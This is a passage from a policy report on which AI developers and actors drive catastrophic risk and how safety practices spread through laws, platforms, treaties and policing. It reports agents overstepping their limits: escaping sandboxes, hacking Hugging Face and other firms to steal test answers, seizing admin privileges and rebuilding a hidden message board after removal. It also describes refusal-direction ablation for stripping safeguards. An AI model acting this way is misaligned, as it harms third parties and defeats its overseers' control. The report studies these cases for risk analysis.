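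These explanations are compatible. If the target list was out of date, officers could have made the same mistake with paper maps. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Even with many people checking at once, that pace leaves less time to notice that a building has become a school. The software can work as designed and still contribute to a disaster by letting a military choose targets faster than people can check them. Nothing suggests that an AI system at Minab pursued goals of its own, so this was not a loss of control in the usual sense.

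### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about limits on Claude shortly before the war. In February 2026 the company refused a demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost its contract, as Krishan (2026) recounts in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic wanted to keep its prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but that it should be able to use a tool it had bought for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier write the rules. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

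The Pentagon's point about accountability is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Anthropic's best reply is that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully buy scattered data about millions of people and use AI to analyse it, which it could never have done by hand. A company is also the first to know how often its model fails, which matters a great deal if the model will choose whom to kill.

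Neither position would have prevented the Minab strike. Amodei said that even if Claude had been involved, this would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the decision. Sabina Nong, who gathered the evidence for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, told Krishan that this is the weakness of limits that prohibit certain uses regardless of the outcome. Claude was also reportedly still running inside Maven after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, which weakens the hope that developers can restrain governments.

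### Whose goals a state's goals differ from

When people say that a state has divergent goals, it matters whose goals they diverge from. The Soviet programme's goals diverged from those of the Soviet public, who unknowingly bore the risk of accidents. Spying sets one government against another, even if each has its own citizens' support. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon disagreed with a developer, and it isn't obvious which side of such a dispute would generally be more careful.

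A government can also take AI safety seriously but use the term to mean controlling what models say. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe". Companies must also keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also describe pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to change their models, such as by removing instructions about diversity. They argue that the methods that teach a model to refuse bomb-making questions work equally well for censorship. A state could therefore be very good at controlling what its models say and still neglect the risk that one helps someone make a virus.

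The gap between a government and its own public probably matters most for catastrophic risk. A government that fears its rivals may still be careful at home if its citizens can find out about accidents and punish it for them. The people of Sverdlovsk could do neither. Rivalry makes this worse by giving officials a reason to hurry and to keep dangerous work secret.

### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

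The clearest interest that rival governments share is avoiding an accident or misunderstanding that hurts them both. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese account, confirms both steps but uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of Trump's preferred "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

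Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would also involve sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would be hard to verify, since nobody can tell from the damage whether a person approved a strike. It would also permit another strike like the one at Minab, as long as a person approved it.

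The governments have given up very little so far. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments' interests overlap most on loss of control, because neither wants a system that its own officials can't stop, and much less on misuse, because both want tools for spying and fighting. Even on loss of control, an incident channel works only if the people who use it know what has happened, and leaders may not know. Gorbachev's officials, for example, misled him about Soviet weapons laboratories.

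A wider group of governments took a smaller step that month. On 21 November, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision shows that these governments would accept some limits on their rivals' weapons, but not yet that they would accept binding limits on their own. (Whether agreements like these can reach state programmes in general is a separate question.)

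### How many states can train, modify or buy capable models

Only two countries clearly have the means to train frontier models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a count of significant AI models released in 2025 in which the United States had 59, China 35, and France and Britain one each. The United States also has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. Most of the leading models belong to companies, so a government that wants one has to persuade, pay or compel a developer. Perhaps ten to twenty other states could train a weaker model if they made it a priority. Ball and Hackemann list Russia, Iran, Belarus, Vietnam and Thailand among the governments that have reportedly tried to build or steer models to suit their politics.

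Far more states could modify a model. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million, which almost any defence ministry could afford, so the main limit is skilled staff. Researchers in 76 countries have built the biological AI tools in the Global Risk Index, which suggests that roughly 50 to 100 governments could find people able to do the work. The remaining states can buy access to a finished model or download one. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models, according to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

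Far fewer states might use AI for weapons of mass death. In recent reports on compliance with arms treaties, the US State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both governments deny. Neither country trains frontier models, but both can download open-weight models. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability.

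## Which ways of spreading safety practice reach which kind

A diffusion channel is a route by which safety methods or norms spread to other developers, such as published tools, law or talks between governments. A channel has to do something different for each kind of developer. An under-resourced developer needs money, staff or knowledge. A negligent developer already has those, so it has to stand to lose something if it skips precautions. For an ideological opponent, the channel has to either provide a reason to reconsider or make safeguards harder to remove. Criminals and mass-casualty actors have to lose access to capable models. A state will usually hold back only if it believes its rivals are doing the same.

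### Published methods and free tools

Careful developers and public institutes give away many of their methods. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for testing models, and Meta has released Llama Guard, a filter that screens what users ask and what a model answers. Nobody has to use these tools, so sharing them works only on developers who want to be careful, or who would want to if they understood the danger.

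Some well-meaning developers badly need help with safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that such people can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. The founders of the fictional Marlpit Labs made this mistake. A free test would have helped them only if it was sensitive enough to detect the missing refusals.

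Evidence that publishing safety methods changes what developers do is mixed. Evo 2's developers and DeepSeek both used published ideas, but hardly any biological models besides Evo 2 have a documented safeguard, even though the idea of filtering data is public. Publishing methods does little where nobody expects researchers to use them. Journals and research funders could create that expectation by asking for a short risk assessment with each new model, which would also reach university groups that AI laws don't cover. Tests for dangerous biology are harder to spread because they need specialists as well as software.

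### Company frameworks and public rankings

A frontier safety framework gives other companies wording and thresholds to copy, and it lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. But it binds only the company that wrote it, and until governments began to write frameworks into law, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

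The low scores partly reflect a high bar. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and that comparison is a better measure of how well practice spreads. The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Copying the best governance provisions would bring a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. These provisions are public, and at least one competitor has accepted each of them, yet most companies haven't copied them. That is discouraging, because these companies have far more safety staff than most developers.

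The frameworks offer even less to copy on loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that precautions against it are "vastly underdeveloped" and that most companies describe research they hope to do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies measure their risk against competitors' models, as DeepSeek now does, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

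SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework scores badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A company's conduct can also be worse than its framework. xAI broke its promise to share test results when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. An early draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, but the final version dropped them.

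Six companies that had promised a safety framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had not published one when SaferAI did its assessment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

Public rankings add some pressure. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public scores, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But a company can also stop cooperating, as xAI did when it didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Rankings put no pressure on developers too small to appear in them, and some builders of uncensored models would be proud of a low score.

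### Hosting-platform rules

Most small developers publish through a few websites, mainly Hugging Face for models and GitHub for code. These sites can delete a file, close an account or make users apply for access. Their rules apply to everyone who uploads, including pseudonymous users whom a regulator would struggle to find.

Access control is probably the most useful feature for university biologists. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require users to request access before downloading a model, so a research group doesn't need to build its own system, though it still needs somebody to decide whom to let in.

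Uncensored models look easier to restrict because a few people make most of them. Going by 10a Labs' count, Hugging Face could remove a large share of them by closing about 25 accounts, but it was still hosting thousands in early 2026.

If a site removed models, users would probably upload many of them elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media later reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Removal can still discourage casual users, who may not bother to look elsewhere, so it helps against harms that add up from many small cases. It does much less against someone planning mass murder, who needs only one surviving copy.

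### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Laws can impose a cost on developers that would otherwise ignore a risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

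Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

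None of the nine Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count is on the Commission's list. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing the code doesn't make a company careful, since Mistral signed it and came last in two rankings of nine companies.

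The AI Office's powers are only four months old, and it has so far preferred persuasion. It has held technical discussions with companies since 2025, and an official told Tech Policy Press that the office intends to continue a "constructive dialogue" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The best evidence that legal pressure can work comes from Britain, where X restricted Grok's image editing soon after an investigation began under a different law.

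The duties on systemic risk do not apply to most small developers. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than any university has used to train a protein model. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify someone else's general-purpose model take on its developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* describes a stricter rule for high-risk systems, which makes anyone who substantially modifies one responsible for the result. But a system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as scoring loan applications, and an uncensored chatbot usually has no declared purpose.

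### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

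SB 53 lets the state enforce promises that were voluntary, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. A company could respond by writing a vaguer framework, for example by promising to "consider" a pause rather than to pause, because a vaguer promise is harder to break.

SB 53's fines are also small. If a precaution costs $5 million a year, a company that cares only about money would save by skipping it and paying a single $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's rule, a company with $100 billion in revenue could be fined $3 billion, so the precaution would be worthwhile if the chance of receiving the full fine were more than 1 in 600. In practice, bad publicity and lawsuits could cost a company more than a Californian fine, which makes SB 53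 a stronger deterrent than its fines alone. It still can't affect a developer whose revenue is below the threshold.

### The American decision on open-weight models

The US government has no comparable law and relies on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets developers of the most capable models give the government early access for cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, Reuters reported that the administration had told leading AI companies it would not safety-test open-weight models (*Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, 2026). The one-sentence report cited two people familiar with the discussions.

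Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reports that the scheme's unpublished rules covered only closed models, which the government would review for 30 days before release. The rules also stated that nothing in them should restrict open models after release. American officials can download and test an open-weight model once it is released, as they did with DeepSeek's, but by then nobody can recall it.

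The exclusion may not last. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models with frontier abilities. A fuller summary of WIRED's report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), says officials had competing concerns. Businesses might avoid open models if only closed ones could get official approval, but a month of testing could slow down the Americans who build open models. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed the scheme's coverage as an unanswered question.

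Including open models in the scheme would not bring in Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek the American government's approval. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's and Alibaba's models. The administration has considered other tools, such as letting American companies host Chinese models only if they accept liability for security breaches. That would change who uses the models in the United States without affecting who downloads them elsewhere.

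### Agreements between governments

Governments can take a practice that a few companies have adopted and recommend it to everyone. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the G7 countries did this in 2023, when they wrote a code of conduct that drew heavily on voluntary promises American companies had made to the Biden White House. The code, which covers testing for biological threats, was also voluntary, and political interest soon faded. The G7's main statement on AI in 2025 did not contain the word "safety". Some practical work continued, including joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes.

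State programmes need verifiable agreements, because each government wants proof that its rivals are also holding back. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme despite the ban. The dialogue and incident channel that China and the United States agreed in 2026 don't let either side check the other's military work. An agreement on training frontier models might be verifiable, because training needs large data centres that inspectors could find. An agreement on how armies use models would be much harder to verify, because a modified model fits on a few hard drives.

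### Policing and account bans

The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. This works only on people who use a model through a company's service, but most profit-seeking criminals do, and they find open-weight models less useful. Bans are less effective when another company is careless. For example, a criminal Anthropic banned could have moved to Grok 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Criminals can also use a stolen API key until someone notices. State hackers can lose accounts too, but their governments can give them other models.

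Police can stop people who never come to an AI company's attention. Even arrests for an unrelated offence temporarily disrupted Aum's weapons work. A lone attacker gives police much less to notice, especially if he uses a model running on his own computer.

### Defaults, customers, insurers and computing power

Safe defaults are precautions that people get unless they remove them. If a base model never learned much about making viruses, everyone who fine-tunes it starts with a model that lacks this knowledge, including people who would never have omitted it themselves. Further training can restore some of the ability.

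Customers can refuse to buy from careless suppliers. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* gives the example of American banking guidance from 2011, under which banks should manage the risk of errors in the models they use, including those they bought. Customer pressure doesn't reach people who give uncensored models away, because they have no customers.

Insurers could charge careless companies more. But a pandemic would cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums would mostly reflect smaller harms.

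Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips or make cloud companies check who rents them. These measures could limit who trains frontier models, but they hardly affect fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power.

### How far each channel reaches

A strong mark in the table means the channel supplies what most developers of that kind lack. A weak mark means it reaches only some of them, or they can easily avoid it. The marks are judgements, since hardly anyone has measured these effects.

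| Channel | Under-resourced developer | Negligent developer | Ideological opponent | Profit-seeking criminal | Mass-casualty actor | State programme | Reason for the strong mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and free tools | Strong | Weak | None | None | None | Weak | Evo 2's developers filtered their data at little cost, so for many groups the missing part is knowledge |
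| Company frameworks and rankings | Weak | Weak | None | None | None | None | |
| Hosting-platform rules | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | |
| Laws on AI developers | Weak | Strong | Weak | None | None | None | X restricted Grok within days of a British investigation |
| Agreements between governments | None | Weak | None | None | None | Weak | |
| Policing and account bans | None | None | None | Strong | Weak | Weak | Most criminals rent commercial models, and their jailbreaks rarely lasted a week |

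No channel has a strong influence on ideological opponents, mass-casualty actors or state programmes. But most of the first two groups, and many states, depend on models that somebody else trained. A law that kept one company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model would protect against everyone who might have modified it. The gaps in the law are therefore worse than they appear. Builders of uncensored models start mainly from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Neither company has signed the EU code, and the American scheme initially excluded open models.

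The marks apply mostly to misuse. Methods for preventing loss of control should be easier to spread in one respect, because even a gang or a defence ministry wants its own systems to obey it, and might adopt a free method that made them more reliable. The exception is someone who wants a system to act outside human control. The main difficulty is that careful companies have few proven methods to pass on, judging by SaferAI's scores.

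### Whether published safety methods help hostile actors

Some safety research has made safeguards easier to remove. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that a chatbot's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal activity, roughly a pattern of numbers that appears when the model is about to refuse. Erasing that pattern removes most refusals without retraining. Builders of uncensored models took up the technique. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool, which automates it, preceded the sharp rise in new uncensored models. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a virus has a similar problem, because it also lists the steps that matter.

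This is a good reason to withhold particular details, but not to stop publishing safety methods. Knowing how to write a risk assessment, filter training data or release a model in stages helps an attacker very little. Researchers already withhold some of the more sensitive details, such as some of FAR.AI's attacks and RAND's list of the most dangerous biological tools. But a university group can't fix its tool if it doesn't know the tool is on the list. The assessors could reduce this problem by telling the developers privately.

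### Whether rules push careless work out of sight

Rules can also push work elsewhere or into hiding instead of stopping it. Civitai's users took their models to another site, and the Soviet Union hid its weapons laboratories behind a civilian agency. How much this matters depends on how much people lose by moving. Civitai's users lost very little. A criminal who switches from Claude to a model on his own computer loses some ability, which is useful even though he also becomes harder to watch.

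Outsiders see least of how a frontier company uses its models internally. If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company can keep using a dangerous one for its own research, and outsiders would not see it get out of control. SB 53 makes this harder by covering internal use.

The American scheme creates the opposite incentive. Open models are exempt, so a developer can avoid the 30-day review by publishing its weights. This hardly matters while the scheme is voluntary, because the developer can decline the review anyway. If Congress made the review compulsory and kept the exemption, the easiest way to avoid it would be to publish the weights, which can't be undone.

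## Which kinds plausibly dominate catastrophic risk

An exemption that encourages companies to publish their models' weights would do great harm if most catastrophic risk came from the people who download models, and much less if it came from the companies themselves. Thousands of people can modify an open-weight model, while only seven to twenty developers can afford to train one near the frontier. The larger group isn't necessarily more dangerous, because most of its members may be unable or unwilling to cause a catastrophe.

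### A model with three numbers

Suppose a group has *N* members that act independently. In any year, each member has a chance *c* of holding a dangerous capability, such as a model good enough to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. A member that holds the capability has a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe with it, on purpose or by accident.

Each member's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore c multiplied by a, or ca, and its chance of not causing one is 1 − ca. The group gets through the year safely only if every member does, which has a chance of (1 − ca)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

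P = 1 − (1 − ca)^N

In an invented example, five careless frontier developers each have a ca of 1%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Another 10,000 people modify open-weight models. If their c is 0.1% and their a is 0.01%, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the group's chance is only 0.1%. But if someone publishes a much stronger model and c rises to 10%, the group's chance becomes 9.5%, almost twice that of the developers, even though the group is no larger or more hostile than before.

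When c × a is this small, P is close to N × c × a. For the modifiers, N × a equals 1, so the group's risk is roughly c and exceeds the developers' risk when c is above about 5%. Doubling N or a would have the same effect as doubling c. But which group is more dangerous depends mainly on access, because the number of modifiers and their intentions probably change slowly, whereas one release can multiply c a hundredfold in a day.

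The model helps show which facts matter, but we can't use it to make a forecast because nobody knows the value of *a*. Goldstein and Sastry warn in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether people who worry about malicious use have misjudged how likely or severe it is.

### How soon new abilities become available to everyone

The evidence about c is much better, because researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

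AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, in two ways. It first gave the model 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the model attack simulated networks from start to finish without help. On one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

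The simulated networks had no defenders working to stop the attack, so these results overstate what either model could do to a well-protected company. AISI also warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match two closed models from April 2026, whose gains in hacking ability were among the largest it had seen. The gap may have stopped shrinking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That figure comes from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, so it isn't strictly comparable with AISI's.

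Epoch AI's latest estimate is that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months (*Open-weight models*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap, about 4.4 months, in the length of task that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Most of these gaps are shorter than the six months to a year that Epoch AI once estimated.

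All of these estimates compare models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, so the public may be further behind the companies' own staff than estimated.

Neither price nor safeguards would keep many people from using the published models. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but this hardly hindered AISI, which just asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attack software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

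But a gap of a few months in hacking doesn't show how soon amateurs will be able to make a biological virus. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. For biology, c also depends on laboratory skill and materials, which nobody can download.

### Shared causes and unequal harm

The formula assumes that members of a group act independently, which is false for people who modify models. Nearly all of them depend on the same few releases, so they gain a dangerous ability together or not at all.

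Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a company publishes a model that gives all 10,000 modifiers a dangerous capability, and that otherwise none of them has it. Each modifier still has a 10% chance of having it, as in the earlier example. If the company publishes the model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. The overall chance is therefore 6.3%, which is lower than the 9.5% when modifiers acquire the capability independently. But the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Because the entire risk depends on one company's decision, preventing the release would reduce the risk more than finding and stopping thousands of the people who might use the model.

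Failures at different frontier developers also have common causes. The companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so a flaw that makes one company's model hard to control may be present in its competitors' models. If the five careless developers shared every flaw and always failed together, the chance of any failure would be 1% instead of 4.9%, but a failure would involve all five.

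The formula also counts every catastrophe equally. Suppose that an accident at a frontier developer would kill 100 million people, while an attack by a modifier would kill 1 million. With c at 10%, modifiers are twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, but developers would still account for 50 times as many expected deaths (5 million a year compared with 100,000). The ranking would reverse if the modifier attacked with a contagious virus and the developer's accident was a computer failure that engineers could repair. Any claim that one kind of actor dominates therefore needs an estimate of severity as well as likelihood.

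### How many there are of each kind

The cases of each kind of actor give rough values for N. The table's two right-hand columns are judgements about how each kind might contribute to loss of control and to misuse.

| Kind | Rough number | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced developer | Several hundred groups build biological models, and dozens of these groups may have built dangerous ones | Unlikely, because their models don't act alone | Mainly by supplying tools to others |
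| Negligent developer | 7 to 20 developers can train models near the frontier. In mid-2026, six of nine leading companies lacked a safety measure that a competitor had | The most likely source | By publishing weights, or by guarding models poorly |
| Ideological opponent | A few hundred remove refusals on principle, and a few dozen do much of the work | Only once open-weight models are capable enough | By supplying models that don't refuse |
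| Profit-seeking criminal | Several hundred to a few thousand use AI for serious crime, and perhaps a few dozen alter weights | Possible with unsupervised hacking agents | Mostly financial harm |
| Mass-casualty actor | Four known biological efforts in about forty years, two of which clearly aimed at mass death | Could release an agent on purpose | The most willing, but usually the least able |
| State programme | Two countries can train frontier models, 10 to 20 more could train weaker ones, and 50 to 100 could modify one | Possible in the two leading countries | Able, but usually deterred |

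The numbers can't go straight into the formula because they measure different things. Some are counts of every known developer, while the number for mass-casualty actors is a count of attempts over four decades. Some actors, such as a company whose engineers work for an army, belong in two rows.

Access also differs between loss of control and misuse. Loss of control requires a capable enough system but no ill will, so c is close to 1 for a frontier developer once such systems exist. It is close to 0 for nearly everyone else until an open-weight model catches up. The people most likely to cause harm through misuse seldom have the ability themselves and usually depend on someone else to provide it.

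Ordinary users can already lose control of AI agents in small ways. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described a man who asked an AI agent to book him into a gym class. The agent broke into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. An open-weight model as capable as today's frontier models could do something similar for far more people, but probably nothing catastrophic.

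### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence about loss of control comes from OpenAI, a company that publishes its safeguards. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous attacker had got into its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had done it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had removed their guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access. In one test, the models looked for existing answers instead of solving the problem. Without being told to, they got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They also hacked other companies, and it was several days before OpenAI realised they had escaped.

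OpenAI had already received a warning. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's researchers later disclosed that since May, agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages and helping each other finish. On 4 July, a change the agents had made to an internal system caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrative privileges. It revoked the privileges, fixed the weakness, removed the agents' message board and continued training, but the agents built another message board within days. Records of their reasoning suggest that some of them recognised they were going beyond the test and continued anyway.

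One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. That same month, FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards on the version that OpenAI sells. Those safeguards are meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and OpenAI had removed them for its own tests. A company's good record against misuse therefore provides little assurance about what happens on its own servers.

Other companies then checked their own systems. Anthropic found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked three organisations, starting as early as April. Meta found similar cases. Developers that have reported nothing may have had no escapes or may not have looked for them. A company with two or three safety staff would be less likely to notice an escape, so the known cases probably make careful companies look worse than careless ones.

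The incident is good evidence that frontier developers can lose control of their systems for days. It is only weak evidence about how often this would end in catastrophe, because the damage seems to have been limited and stealing the answers to a test is far from killing a million people. It does show that *a* in the formula isn't zero, even for developers with published safeguards.

OpenAI's response is also some evidence that its published rules matter. It said it was monitoring its internal agents more, improving security and slowing research. In August it announced that its next model, Astra, might be the first to reach the "critical" level for hacking under its safety framework, a threshold that a company without such a framework wouldn't have had. It paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards and delayed the release.

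### What 272 experts estimated

Expert opinion is an alternative to a formula with invented numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

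The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming cost-effective precautions. The table gives their average estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for the four risks most relevant to careless developers.

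| Risk | Business as usual | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These estimates are probably too high if "catastrophic" means mass death, because serious damage to democracy or privacy, or a large financial loss, could also count. According to the survey itself, specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though with a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths.

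The survey had no question about which kinds of developer or attacker are most dangerous. Its category for weapons and cyberattacks covers both national autonomous weapons programmes and lone individuals with ordinary AI tools. Its "dangerous capabilities" category includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the survey doesn't clearly separate misuse from loss of control.

The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. But the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of who causes a risk, who has the skills to address it and who ought to. An expert could therefore give developers the top score without thinking them the most likely cause of the risk. The survey also put all general-purpose developers in one category, so it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from xAI.

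### The case that well-funded developers dominate

Well-funded developers look most dangerous when the concern is loss of control. They are the first to develop models with each new ability, they run those models internally before the public sees them, and they have enough computing power to run thousands of agents at once. Carelessness alone would be enough to cause a disaster.

Some safety researchers plan for a company that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Its few worried employees would have a small share of the computing power and could take only precautions that didn't slow anyone else down. If such a company led the field, its safety practices might determine the outcome for everyone. If several companies were equally advanced, at least one of them would probably be careless, and that could be enough to endanger everyone.

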